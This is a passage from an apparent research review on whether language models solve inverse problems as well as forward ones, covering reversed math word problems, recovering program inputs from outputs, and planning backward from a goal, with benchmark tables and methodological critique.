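| AIME 2025 | 0.4 / 7.5 | 1.1 / 23.2 | 4.6 / 36.8 | 16.4 / 43.6 | 41.8 / 28.9 | 32.1 / 22.9 |

On GSM8K, the gap has almost disappeared for the strongest models. Eight of the 20 models solved at least 90% of the original problems, and seven of these scored within two points of their original scores on the reversed ones. Better models are only part of the reason. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the older models in the test, solved 57.4% of the originals, about the same as GPT-3.5's 58.4% in Deb and colleagues' test, but its gap was 14.5 points, compared with 47.6 for GPT-3.5. Mixtral was tested on naturally worded problems that another model had already solved, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

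A clear gap remains on AgentCoMa, whose problems combine arithmetic with common sense. The three strongest models there, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B, lost 13 to 27.5 points.

Results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, were mixed. All nine of the DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Qwen3 models did worse on the reversed 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, all 11 Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models did better on the reversed versions, often by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems may explain part of these gains, but chance alone would not make all 11 models improve. Guessing may have contributed, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while the numbers in the text of a problem are often small and so easier to guess. The filter could also have contributed, because it kept only reversed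 problems that Gemini could solve.

A model can have similar scores in the two directions even when its results on many individual problems differ. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, several models failed the reversed versions of some problems they had solved and solved the reversed versions of others they had failed. Some of these differences would appear even if the models attempted the same problem twice. Zhao and colleagues reduced this effect by using the majority result from the ten attempts, but they don't report how often a second set of ten attempts at the original problem would disagree with the first.

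They also found that models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain this, because models from every family should fail on difficult problems, and they list memorized answers among the possible causes. But related models share training data and methods, so they could easily have the same weaknesses in algebra. They also observed that models sometimes answer a reversed problem with the answer to the original, and they take this as a sign of memorization. This is weak evidence, because the reversed problem includes the original answer, so the model may have copied it from the prompt.

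A more direct way to tell a procedure from a surface mapping is to reverse problems that a model can already solve. Zhao and colleagues did this with GSM8K problems that models still solved when the names and numbers changed, and the models failed many of the reversed versions. The models may have been using a surface rule like "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", or the reversed problems may simply have been harder.

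In a September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 96.4% on GSM8K and 90.3% on the study's 300 "backward" problems. The 6.1-point difference is not a directional gap, because the 300 problems are not inverses of GSM8K problems, and a third of them ask for an error in a worked solution, which involves no inversion. Qwen3-14B got 29 of the 300 wrong. Its accuracy on the 100 true inverses, which exchange knowns and unknowns, could be anywhere from 71% to 100%, depending on how many of the 29 errors were among them.

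Liu and colleagues also report that Qwen3-14B scored 92.4% on "GSM8K-B". This set contains ordinary GSM8K problems that they judged easier to solve by working backward, and should not be confused with Deb and colleagues' inverted collection. The printed percentages fit a set of 79 problems, so the model solved only about three fewer than it would have at its accuracy on GSM8K as a whole. Liu and colleagues also examined stronger closed models, including GPT-5, but give no figures for them. These models still failed some of the problems suited to backward reasoning. They made no obvious calculation mistakes, but they missed possible cases, relied on unproven assumptions or ignored conditions in the problem.

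None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on matched pairs. School problems are too easy to reveal much about such models, since several open models already score near 96% in both directions on GSM8K.

### Whether inverse practice improves forward accuracy

If the two directions draw on one skill, practice in either should help the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a solution to each training problem, an inverse version of the problem, and a solution to that. They then trained smaller models on different parts of this material and tested them on forward problems. Mistral-7B, which scored 54.7% on GSM8K before any of this training, gave these results:

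| What the model learned to write | Forward accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Solutions to inverse problems only | 54.7% |
| Forward solutions only | 57.1% |
| Forward solutions and inverse problems | 57.9% |
| Forward solutions, inverse problems and their solutions | 60.6% |

Training on inverse problems alone did not improve forward accuracy. Combining them with forward problems did, but the combination also gave the model more training material. For comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced the inverse material with a second forward solution to each problem. In their main results, Mistral scored 59.1% with the second solution and 60.9% with the inverse material, while Google's Gemma-7B scored 57.4% and 57.2%, respectively. Inverse problems therefore seem to improve forward accuracy on school mathematics little more than additional forward solutions do.

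*BackMATH* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) provides weaker evidence. Zhang and Xiong trained Llama-2-7B on about 14,000 inverse problems, together with models that scored each step of its reasoning. The trained model solved 68.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 66.5% for MetaMath, an earlier model whose training data already included inverted GSM8K problems. Zhang and Xiong used a sample of 500 problems, so the improvement amounts to about eight problems and could easily be due to chance. On the harder MATH collection, adding a model that scored the inverse reasoning raised accuracy from 15.1% to 21.9%, but they did not test whether the same amount of extra feedback on forward problems would have worked as well.

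When Zhang and Xiong had ChatGPT invert problems to make their data, its most common kind of error was to return an equivalent problem with the same answer. Asked to invert "Solve 2x + 3 = 7", for example, it only replaced x with t. A real inverse would give the solution, 2, and ask for one of the other numbers, such as the 7. When they pointed out that the answer was still the same, ChatGPT tended to change the answer and leave the problem as it was.

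With a strong model, there is less to gain and something to lose. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B first on easier and then on harder backward problems, with some forward ones mixed in. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and a suitable choice between forward and backward reasoning:

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | 300 backward problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
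| Before training | 96.4% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 90.3% |
| After easier problems | 96.8% | 94.4% | 55.0% | 90.3% |
| After harder problems | 96.4% | 94.0% | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 97.2% | 94.8% | 66.7% | 93.0% |

The AIME score fell by almost 12 points after the first stage and recovered fully only with reinforcement learning, which also used additional ordinary problems. AIME is a small test, so 12 points is about seven problems. Still, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score followed a similar pattern, falling from 56.7% to 48.3% and then rising to 58.3%. The final gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 are about one point each and may have come from the reinforcement learning.

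Forward practice helps with inverse problems, which is the clearest sign that the two share a skill. Chen and colleagues also tested their training methods on a reversed version of GSM8K written by GPT-4. A model solved 17.4% of these problems before training, 27.5% after training on forward solutions alone and 32.1% after training on both directions. Forward training alone therefore produced about 70% of the total improvement. Some of that gain may just reflect greater familiarity with the style of GSM8K, which the reversed problems keep. But forward practice also trains a model to read the story and work out how its quantities are related, which both directions require. GPT-3.5 could often do that part when it wrote equations for an equation solver, even where it failed to undo the calculation itself.

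## Program benchmarks: recovering an input from an output

In a program benchmark, the prompt contains the whole forward map f, so the model does not first have to find an equation in a story, as it does with a school word problem. The only facts it needs from memory are those about the programming language. Running the program checks any input the model proposes, even when more than one is correct.

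### One function with a single answer, and one with many

One function in CRUXEval, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, writes each character of a text followed by its lowercase form. In the forward task, the model receives the input "lalak" and must predict the output, "llaallaakk". In the inverse task, it receives "llaallaakk" and must find an input that produces it. The first character of each pair is the original, so taking every other character recovers "lalak", the only correct answer. GPT-4 answered "LAK", which the function turns into "LlAaKk".

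Another function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1000 and "Not found" for all others. It also excludes 6174, but this check is redundant because 6174 is already out of range. In the forward task, the input is 6173, so the correct output is "Not found". The inverse task is to find an input that returns "Not found", and infinitely many do, including 5000, 0 and −3. GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" on the forward task, but it did not consistently fail the inverse task. Solving this inverse task is weak evidence of the model's ability because so many answers are correct.

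Gu and colleagues drew their 800 functions from about 102,000 short programs that another model, Code Llama 34B, wrote around 69 of Python's built-in methods for text, lists and dictionaries. They discarded programs with demanding arithmetic and kept those that a good programmer should be able to work through in their head in about a minute. This largely excludes functions that are easy to run but very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large primes. Failing the inverse task is therefore better evidence that a model lacks a procedure than failing it on an arbitrary program would be.

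### How closely the two scores go together

GPT-4's directional gap on CRUXEval changed sign when it could write out its reasoning:

| GPT-4 | Predicting the output (forward) | Finding an input (inverse) | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 63% | 67% | −4 points |
| With a chain of thought | 81.9% | 74.8% | 7.1 points |

Chain-of-thought reasoning raised scores by about 19 points on predicting outputs and 8 points on recovering inputs. Gu and colleagues find this difference unsurprising, since predicting an output only requires following the program line by line, while finding an input takes harder reasoning. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Code Llama 13B did not improve at recovering inputs when they used a chain of thought.

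Forward and inverse scores rose together across the 20 models tested, with the GPT models as a possible exception. This counts against a sharp split between the two skills. If models had learned a separate surface mapping for each direction, we would expect some to do well in one and badly in the other, depending on their training data. Unlike these 20 models, the models trained on invented celebrities did show that pattern, with nearly perfect scores in one direction and zero in the other.

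But larger models are better at most things, so size alone could make two unrelated skills correlate. The correlation also doesn't show how the two skills are related on individual functions.

For GPT-4 with a chain of thought, Gu and colleagues also give counts for individual functions. In ten attempts at each task, it never got the output right for 54 functions and never found an input for 65. It failed completely in both directions on 22. If failures in the two directions were unrelated, we would expect only 54 × 65 ÷ 800, or about 4. Yule's Q for these counts is

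(22 × 703 − 32 × 43) ÷ (22 × 703 + 32 × 43) ≈ 0.84,

so the link is strong. Part of it must come from some functions simply being harder than others. And of the 65 functions with no successful inverse, 43 had an output that GPT-4 predicted correctly at least once.

One of the 22 double failures seems to have a single cause. The function swaps the first and last items of a list, then the next pair inward, and so on to the middle. Then it starts again one place further in, and then again. In a list of six, it swaps the outer pair once, the next pair twice, which restores it, and the middle pair three times:

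[16, 14, 12, 7, 9, 11] → [11, 14, 7, 12, 9, 16].

GPT-4 predicted [11, 9, 7, 12, 14, 16], the original list in reverse order. When it had to find an input for the correct output, one of its answers was again that list in reverse order. The program closely resembles the standard code for reversing a list, and GPT-4 apparently treated it as such. This mistake, based on surface resemblance, occurs in both directions, so it does not add to the gap between them.

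Many other forward errors look like slips in execution. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CODEREASONER*, examined 50 wrong output predictions by Qwen2.5-7B. In 47 of them, the model had described the program correctly and then made a mistake while stepping through it. For example, it wrote that a loop would run only if the text contained an "a", then ran the loop on "biec". *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that CWM, a model that Meta trained on records of running programs, predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. Text outputs made up 46% of the total but 73% of CWM's errors. A model that loses track of characters will do so whether it is predicting an output or recovering an input, which may be another reason the two scores rise together.

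### Encoding a text and getting it back

Maveli and colleagues designed their compression benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, to test whether a model's answers in the two directions fit together. Lossless compression makes this easy to state. For every text x,

decode(encode(x)) = x.

Run-length encoding, for instance, turns "aaabbbcc" into "a3b3c2", and decoding restores the original. If a model encodes the text as "a3b2c2" and then decodes its own answer correctly, it gets "aaabbcc", which is missing a "b", so the round trip fails.

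A completed round trip shows that the two steps agree, but not that either is right. If a model always wrote counts one too low when encoding and added one to each when decoding, it would restore every text from a wrong code. GPT-4's reading of the list function would also complete the round trip, since reversing a list twice gives back the original. Maveli and colleagues guard against this by also comparing each step with the correct answer.

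The benchmark used 250 texts, including strings of repeated letters, server logs, configuration files and small tables. The four compression methods were run-length encoding, arithmetic coding, a dictionary method called LZW, and Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes. The benchmark tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion weights. Each model had to encode text both by running the encoder and by inverting the decoder, and to decode it both by running the decoder and by inverting the encoder.

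Comparing the two ways of doing the same job avoids the distortion that the difficulty of decoding causes in the directional gap. These are the shares of texts for which at least one of five attempts was right, for run-length encoding:

| Model | Encoding: run the encoder | Encoding: undo the decoder | Decoding: run the decoder | Decoding: undo the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 57.6% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 61.2% |
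| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.1% | 44.1% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.4% | 28.4% | 41.6% | 33.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 13.6% | 13.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Yi-Coder-9B | 14.0% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 9.6% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

The first two models, which were the only large ones in the table with training in written reasoning, did better when they had to undo a program than when they had to run one. On the other three methods, too, QwQ never did worse at undoing. (On Huffman encoding this was a tie, because all 15 models scored 0% with either program.)

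Maveli and colleagues suggest that the decoder is easier to invert than the encoder is to simulate. The run-length decoder is only a few lines long, but this can't explain the last two columns, where QwQ did better with the longer program. Perhaps it recognized a textbook method from either program and relied on what it had learned in training. The prompts for the undoing tasks encourage this by stating whether the supplied function encodes or decodes and asking the model to work out the opposite function. An unpublished invertible program would test inversion better.

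The prompts for decoding are also confusing. They call the compressed list the function's output, give the model that list, and ask it to predict "the output". A model that took this literally would return the list unchanged. The undoing version does mention a decoding function, which may be why some models did better on it.

### Two fallible steps in a row

Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass the separate tasks but fail the round trip, and they infer that the models' internal representations of the two directions are inconsistent. The published tables give success rates for each task but not for the pair, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

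Even a perfectly consistent model would fail some pairs of encoding and decoding tasks if it made mistakes. On a single attempt, QwQ encoded 32.0% of the texts correctly by running the run-length encoder, and decoded 26.1% correctly by running the decoder. If its mistakes were random and independent, it would get both right in 0.320 × 0.261, or about 8%, of cases, and would fail the other 92% without any conflict between its ideas of encoding and decoding.

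That 8% estimate is too low because some texts are much easier than others. If QwQ had the same 32% chance of encoding every text, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 85% of them (1 − 0.68⁵). The actual share was 57.6%, so its successes must have been concentrated on the easier texts. In a list of the easiest and hardest cases for run-length encoding, 18 of 19 models succeeded on "UUUUUUUU" and none on several long DNA sequences. Let p(x) be the chance of encoding text x correctly and q(x) the chance of decoding it correctly. If mistakes in the two directions are independent for each text, the expected rate of getting both right is the average of p(x) × q(x) over the texts, which exceeds the product of the two averages when the same texts are easy in both directions.

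A fair test needs the control that Kahana used for word pairs. The model would encode each text twice and decode each text twice, and the experimenter would record how often both attempts at the same task succeed. If the model succeeds at both one encoding and one decoding much less often than it succeeds twice at the same task, random mistakes alone cannot explain the disagreement between the two directions. Until someone runs this control, the failed round trips show that the models are unreliable, but not that they are incoherent.

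Maveli and colleagues also had QwQ criticize and revise its own answers. The first round improved its results on arithmetic coding, particularly when it had to undo a program, but further rounds added little. The procedure stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, so QwQ could not change a right answer into a wrong one. The gains therefore probably overstate how much a model would improve without access to the correct answer.

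Fine-tuning QwQ on explanations of program runs helped much more. The scores for all four tasks also help to explain why the gains were so uneven:

| After fine-tuning | Encoding: run the encoder | Encoding: undo the decoder | Decoding: run the decoder | Decoding: undo the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 80.0% | 86.0% | 76.5% | 86.0% |
| LZW | 87.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Arithmetic | 78.6% | 84.6% | 30.8% | 23.1% |
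| Huffman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |

For LZW and arithmetic coding, the model was much worse at decoding than at encoding, but running a program was about as hard for it as undoing one. Decoding remained difficult even when the prompt included the decoder. The samples may have been very small. All four scores for arithmetic coding are consistent with a sample of 13 or 14 texts, where a single text changes the score by about 7 points.

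### Training on missing inputs

Since a computer can check any proposed input, it can mark an unlimited supply of practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes its own problems and then solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model must later predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. In the second task, called abduction, any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

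Training rewards the model for correct solutions and also for writing problems of suitable difficulty. If s is the share of attempts that solve a new problem, the reward for writing it is

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise.

A problem the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and one it solves in seven of eight scores 0.125. Problems it always or never solves score zero. The model therefore keeps practicing near the limit of its ability. It started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

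During training, the model's reasoning grew longest on problems where it had to find an input, because it learned to try one candidate after another until the output matched. A good score reached this way mainly reflects the ability to run programs forward.

The training also helped with mathematics. Averaged over six benchmarks, a general 7-billion-weight Qwen model gained 10.9 points and a version specialized in programming gained 15.2, while other models trained on programming problems gained only 0.65 on average. This contrast looks larger than it is because the models had different starting points. The specialized model rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, but four of the six comparison models started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, which already scored 37.0% before this training. The two that started from the same specialized model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Training on self-made problems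 still produced a larger gain, but the model practiced all three kinds together, so these results don't show how much practice at finding inputs contributed.

*MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) kept the same three kinds of problem and also trained the model to choose how long to reason and in what form. This raised the specialized model's average in mathematics from 39.1% to 42.8% and shortened answers by about half on average across the paper's tests. The inverse task is unchanged, so the improvement must have come from another part of the method.

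Tang and colleagues give a clearer view of what training does to each direction. They took the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and first trained it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on both forward and inverse problems. Then they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers that stayed within a length limit. LiveCodeBench, the second benchmark in this table, uses programs from coding contests:

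| Model | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | LiveCodeBench inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 46.8% |
| Imitation only | 75.1% | 45.6% | 59.0% | 31.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.5% | 68.0% | 61.2% | 48.2% |
| Both | 85.6% | 86.3% | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 90.5% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 65.3% |

After imitation alone, the model's accuracy at finding inputs fell from 66.0% to 45.6%, although it had just practiced this task. Tang and colleagues found that it often reasoned for too long or repeated itself. In one case, it correctly saw that the missing input could be either a text or a list, but looped without choosing one. Having several right answers usually makes an inverse problem easier, but here it prevented the model from answering. The model's better forward score and later recovery to 86.3% suggest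 that it still understood the programs and mostly needed to learn when to stop.

The score of 86.3% is some evidence that the model has a procedure. A single rule like "add the last two numbers and divide by the first" can solve a whole family of bakery problems, but it would solve few of the problems in a set of hundreds of different programs. Tang and colleagues also removed training programs that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with the tests. But they built their training programs systematically around the methods of Python's built-in types, which Gu and colleagues had also used, so the score doesn't guarantee good results on other kinds of programs.

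### Newer models and harder programs

Strong models now do well in both directions on CRUXEval. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 87.4% on a sample of CRUXEval problems, both when predicting outputs and when recovering inputs. It solved between 74.8% and 87.4% of the sample in both directions, depending on how many programs it failed in both.

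On code taken from real software projects, GPT-4.1's score fell to 28.1% for predicting outputs and 14.8% for recovering inputs. The average over six models fell by 52 points for outputs and 64 for inputs, and there was less overlap between the problems solved in each direction. The study suggests that complicated code with many dependencies makes backward reasoning especially hard.

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), which tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, points to a smaller effect. Between the simpler and the more complex problems, average accuracy fell from 72.3% to 36.1% for predicting outputs and from 65.6% to 28.2% for predicting inputs. The gap between the two tasks grew only from 6.7 to 7.9 points, although accuracy for inputs fell from 91% of accuracy for outputs to 78%.

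The programming language also matters. In *TREAT* (2025), GPT-5 predicted every Java output correctly, but even the best models were less reliable at finding inputs for Python programs, and some weaker models scored below 60% on that task.

For models released in 2026, the best figures cover only the forward direction. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 cases without letting it run code. With extended reasoning, it predicted 93.0% of the outputs for inputs that led to short runs, and 77.0% for inputs that made the same programs run longer. With minimal reasoning, it scored 46.2% and 32.9%. Because even a strong model makes this many forward mistakes on long runs, failure to recover an input from such a run would be weak evidence of a separate difficulty with working backward.

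Many models now work as agents that can run code, which makes the forward task trivial and lets them test guesses at an input in moments. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, therefore remove parts of the program itself. The solver has to fill the blanks so that the program takes a prescribed path and returns a prescribed result. In a small example, the program starts with a = 10 and b = 20, sets a third variable c to minus some constant, adds a constant to one of the variables, and returns

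a + 2b + c = 1,050.

The solver may use the constant 500 once and 0 twice. Without any additions, a + 2b is 50, so the solver needs another 1,000. Adding 500 to b provides it, because the formula doubles b, and c must then be 0. Of the 16,200 ways to fill the eight blanks, six work. As on CRUXEval, the grader accepts any valid answer.

Li and colleagues gave 300 larger puzzles of this kind to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with up to an hour and $15 of computation for each puzzle. The models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best of them solved 54% of the large ones. Li and colleagues argue that there are too many combinations to try them all in practice. But the models could still write search programs and use the grader's error messages to improve their guesses, so it is unclear how much of their success came from backward reasoning and how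 much from search.

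## Planning and deduction benchmarks: working backward from a goal

A model that fails to recover a program's input may be bad at working backward, or the program may be hard to undo. Experimenters usually can't tell which, because they have no separate measure of how much work each direction takes. In planning problems, working backward changes only the direction of the search, and a simple search program can solve the problem from either end. Experimenters can count the program's steps in each direction to see which is easier before testing a language model.

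### Counting the steps from each end

For example, a network might have 12 points, with the start at 1 and the goal at 12. Point 1 connects to 2, 3 and 4. Point 2 leads to 5 and 6, point 3 to 7 and 8, and point 4 to 9 and 10. Points 5 to 9 are dead ends, but 10 leads to 11, and 11 leads to the goal. The only route is 1, 4, 10, 11, 12.

Breadth-first search looks up the connections of its starting point, then those of every point it has just found, and so on until it reaches its target.

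| Round | From the start: looks up | Finds | From the goal: looks up | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 to 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 to 10 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 (the goal) | 4 | 9 and 1 (the start) |
| Points looked up | 11 | | 4 | |

The stretch from 10 to 12 is a bottleneck. A search from the goal has only one path to follow there, while a search from the start goes through all the dead ends before reaching it.

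With this count, an experimenter can pick out problems that take equal work from both ends. If a model still does worse backward on those, a harder search can't be the reason. A model that really searches should also do better from whichever end takes less work, so its directional gap should shrink or even reverse as the backward search gets easier.

But a model could pass this second test without searching, because having fewer choices also helps a guesser. A solver that picks an unvisited neighbor at random would get from 1 to 12 one time in six, and from 12 to 1 one time in two.

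*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) uses conditional entropy, another measure that doesn't depend on a model's performance. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question is known. If K equally likely inputs lead to each output, the entropy is zero forward and log K in reverse (2 bits when K is 4). It measures how many answers are possible, but not how hard it is to find one. The two prime factors of a 100-digit number have zero entropy because only one pair fits, but finding them is still hard. The search count is therefore closer to a suitable measure for testing backward reasoning.

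### GPT-4o planning from the goal

Ren and colleagues used this count to test GPT-4o on three kinds of planning problem. In the first, the model had to find the shortest route through a random network of 10 or 12 points. They used both ordinary networks and directed ones, where connections are one-way, and kept only those whose shortest route had five points.

In the second task, the model had to find three operations that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, shifting [4, 0, 0, 5] to the left twice gives [0, 5, 4, 0], and repeating that list gives [0, 5, 4, 0, 0, 5, 4, 0]. The third task was Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the model rearranges stacks of colored blocks. This version used four blocks.

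The model produced up to six candidate plans, checked them itself and submitted one. For the routes, it was prompted to write only the candidate route, so it couldn't write out a search before answering.

On route-finding problems, GPT-4o generally succeeded more often in whichever direction breadth-first search needed fewer steps. But even allowing for that difference in steps, it did worse when it planned backward from the goal. On directed networks with 12 points, it found 62.5% of the routes when planning forward and 29.0% when planning backward. On Blocksworld, it scored 39.5% forward and 20.5% backward.

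Ren and colleagues suggest two causes for the backward deficit: models write from left to right, and the text they learn from is biased. The format of the prompts suggests a third cause for directed networks. Each line lists the nodes that one node leads to, as in "Node 10 points to nodes 0, 8". A model planning forward from 10 can read its options off that line, but a model planning backward from 10 has to scan all the other lines for a 10. The search count doesn't include this extra work. In the undirected networks, each line lists all of a node's neighbors, so both directions are equally easy to look up, and the deficit was only 8 to 13.5 points, compared with 33.5 to 46 in the directed networks.

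### Flipping the problem

As a remedy, Ren and colleagues propose that the model solve the problem with start and goal swapped, then convert its plan into one for the original problem.

Suppose a yellow block is on a red one and the goal is to have both on the table. In the flipped problem, both blocks start on the table and yellow must end up on red. The plan for the flipped problem is to pick up yellow and then put yellow on red. To convert this into a plan for the original problem, the model reverses the order of the steps and replaces each action with its opposite. "Put yellow on red" becomes the first step, "unstack yellow from red", and "pick up yellow" becomes the second, "put down yellow".

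In general, if the flipped plan consists of the actions b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, and aᵢ is the action that undoes bᵢ, the original problem's plan is

aₙ, …, a₂, a₁.

For directed networks, the connections must also be reversed. GPT-4o lists every connection in its new direction, groups the connections by their new starting point, and rewrites the network in the usual format. Ren and colleagues found that this regrouping improved the results, which supports the idea that looking up connections in reverse was part of the difficulty.

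These are the success rates over 200 trials in each setting. In the last two columns, each attempt uses a randomly chosen direction. The percentage after each network size is the chance that any given connection exists.

| Setting | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward or backward | Forward or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, 12 points, 20% | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
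| Undirected, 10 points, 20% | 89.5% | 78.0% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Undirected, 10 points, 30% | 90.5% | 77.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Directed, 12 points, 20% | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Directed, 10 points, 20% | 73.0% | 36.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Directed, 10 points, 30% | 69.5% | 23.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 86.5% |
| Lists: shift, repeat, cut | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
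| Lists: shift, reverse, swap | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Lists: repeat, cut, reverse, swap | 53.5% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Blocksworld | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 48.5% |

Backward planning and flipped planning both search from the original goal, but in flipped planning the model treats that goal as the start and writes its plan in forward order. Flipping removed most or all of the backward-planning deficit in every setting that had a clear one, so GPT-4o could search well from the goal.

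In the undirected networks, both methods require the model to write exactly the same text. For a route from 1 to 3 through 5 and 2, it must write 3, 2, 5, 1 either way. The list of connections also stays the same. Only the labels "initial" and "goal" are swapped, and the instruction changes to match. Yet accuracy was 10 to 14 points higher with the labels swapped. Greater familiarity with planning from a start to a goal can explain that difference, but left-to-right writing can't, because the model writes the same numbers in the same order.

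On lists, the backward deficit nearly vanished when the operations included repeating a list and cutting it in half. The two halves of [0, 5, 4, 0, 0, 5, 4, 0] visibly match, so cutting the list in half is an obvious way to work back. The deficit was 14 points when the operations were shifts, reversals and swaps, which leave no such trace.

On Blocksworld, the flipped problem was still 5 points harder than the original. The original problem describes every stack at the start, but its goal may specify only that the orange block must be on the red one. When the start and goal are swapped, the model has to choose a complete starting position from the many that fit this partial description.

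### Using both directions

Randomly choosing forward or flipped planning for each attempt gave the best results in nine of the ten settings. It improved on forward planning alone by 3 to 17.5 points, excluding the lists that GPT-4o almost always solved anyway.

This gain doesn't require the model to be especially good at working backward. On directed networks with 12 points, forward attempts alone scored 62.5% and ordinary backward attempts alone scored 29.0%, but mixing the two scored 76.0%. Attempts from different ends tend to fail in different ways, which gives the model a more varied set to choose from when it checks its own answers. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o's forward attempts kept moving a block before unstacking it, and only the flipped version avoided the mistake. Mixing helps only if the model can tell good plans from bad ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo approved every Blocksworld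 plan it produced while solving almost none of the problems.

When asked where the bottleneck was, GPT-4o chose to start from the end that required less searching 78.5% of the time on undirected networks and 60.5% of the time on directed ones. With one attempt per problem, it solved 87.5% of the undirected network problems when it chose the direction this way, compared with 78.5% when it always flipped the problem. Choosing the direction didn't help with lists or blocks.

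A model can also learn when to work backward. *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, the 2026 study that trained Qwen3-14B on backward problems, reports that the trained model reasoned backward unprompted 12% of the time on GSM8K, 22% on AIME, 30% on MATH-500 and 79% on the study's own set of backward problems. How often it does so evidently depends on the kind of problem, but these figures don't show whether it chose the direction that took less work.

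*Reason from Future* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the model alternate between backward and forward reasoning at every step. One test is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 12 and 12, a model working back from 24 might choose 12 + 12 as the last step. That leaves a second 12 to be made from 1, 2 and 12, which (2 − 1) × 12 does. Llama3-8B solved 89% of the puzzles this way and visited about 10 intermediate states per puzzle. With a forward method called cumulative reasoning, it solved 19% and visited about 90.

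A bottleneck at the goal could explain the drop in visited states, since a few last steps, such as 12 + 12 or 4 × 6, cover many puzzles. But the two methods also use different prompts and handle failed attempts differently, so search direction may not account for the whole difference.

### Models that learn to write from the goal

If GPT-4o plans badly from the goal because it has had little practice, then a left-to-right model with plenty of practice should be able to do it. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on star-shaped networks, where several arms meet at a center. The route runs from the center to the tip of one arm. A model that starts at the center must pick the right arm on its first step, which requires tracing the whole arm back from its tip. A model that starts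 at the tip has only one possible next step at each point.

They counted how many training examples a model needed to get more than 95% of new routes entirely right. As the stars grew, this number rose steeply for left-to-right models writing from the center, but much more slowly for diffusion models, which can fill in a route in any order. When the training text gave the route from the tip inward, the left-to-right models needed about as few examples as the diffusion models.

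So a left-to-right model can learn to write a plan backward from the goal, and this may even be easier than writing it forward. Of the two causes that Ren and colleagues propose, this makes a lack of training on backward planning the more likely one, although a small model trained only on star graphs is very different from GPT-4o.

The diffusion models also searched for routes in a different order from the one in which the routes were written. The routes ran from center to tip, but the models filled in the tip end first and worked back to the center. On networks with choices at both ends, they began in the middle and worked outward. The diffusion models lost their advantage when Trainin and colleagues asked only for the first point after the center, which prevented the models from filling in the rest of the route first.

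The order of writing matters for a left-to-right model when it forces a decision before the work is done. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) made models give their answers before their reasoning on three sets of problems, two of them in mathematics. A Qwen model lost between 22 and 67 points compared with the usual order, while the diffusion model LLaDA lost less than 15. Diffusion models derived from left-to-right ones, however, may keep some of their sensitivity to order.

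### What is known about newer models

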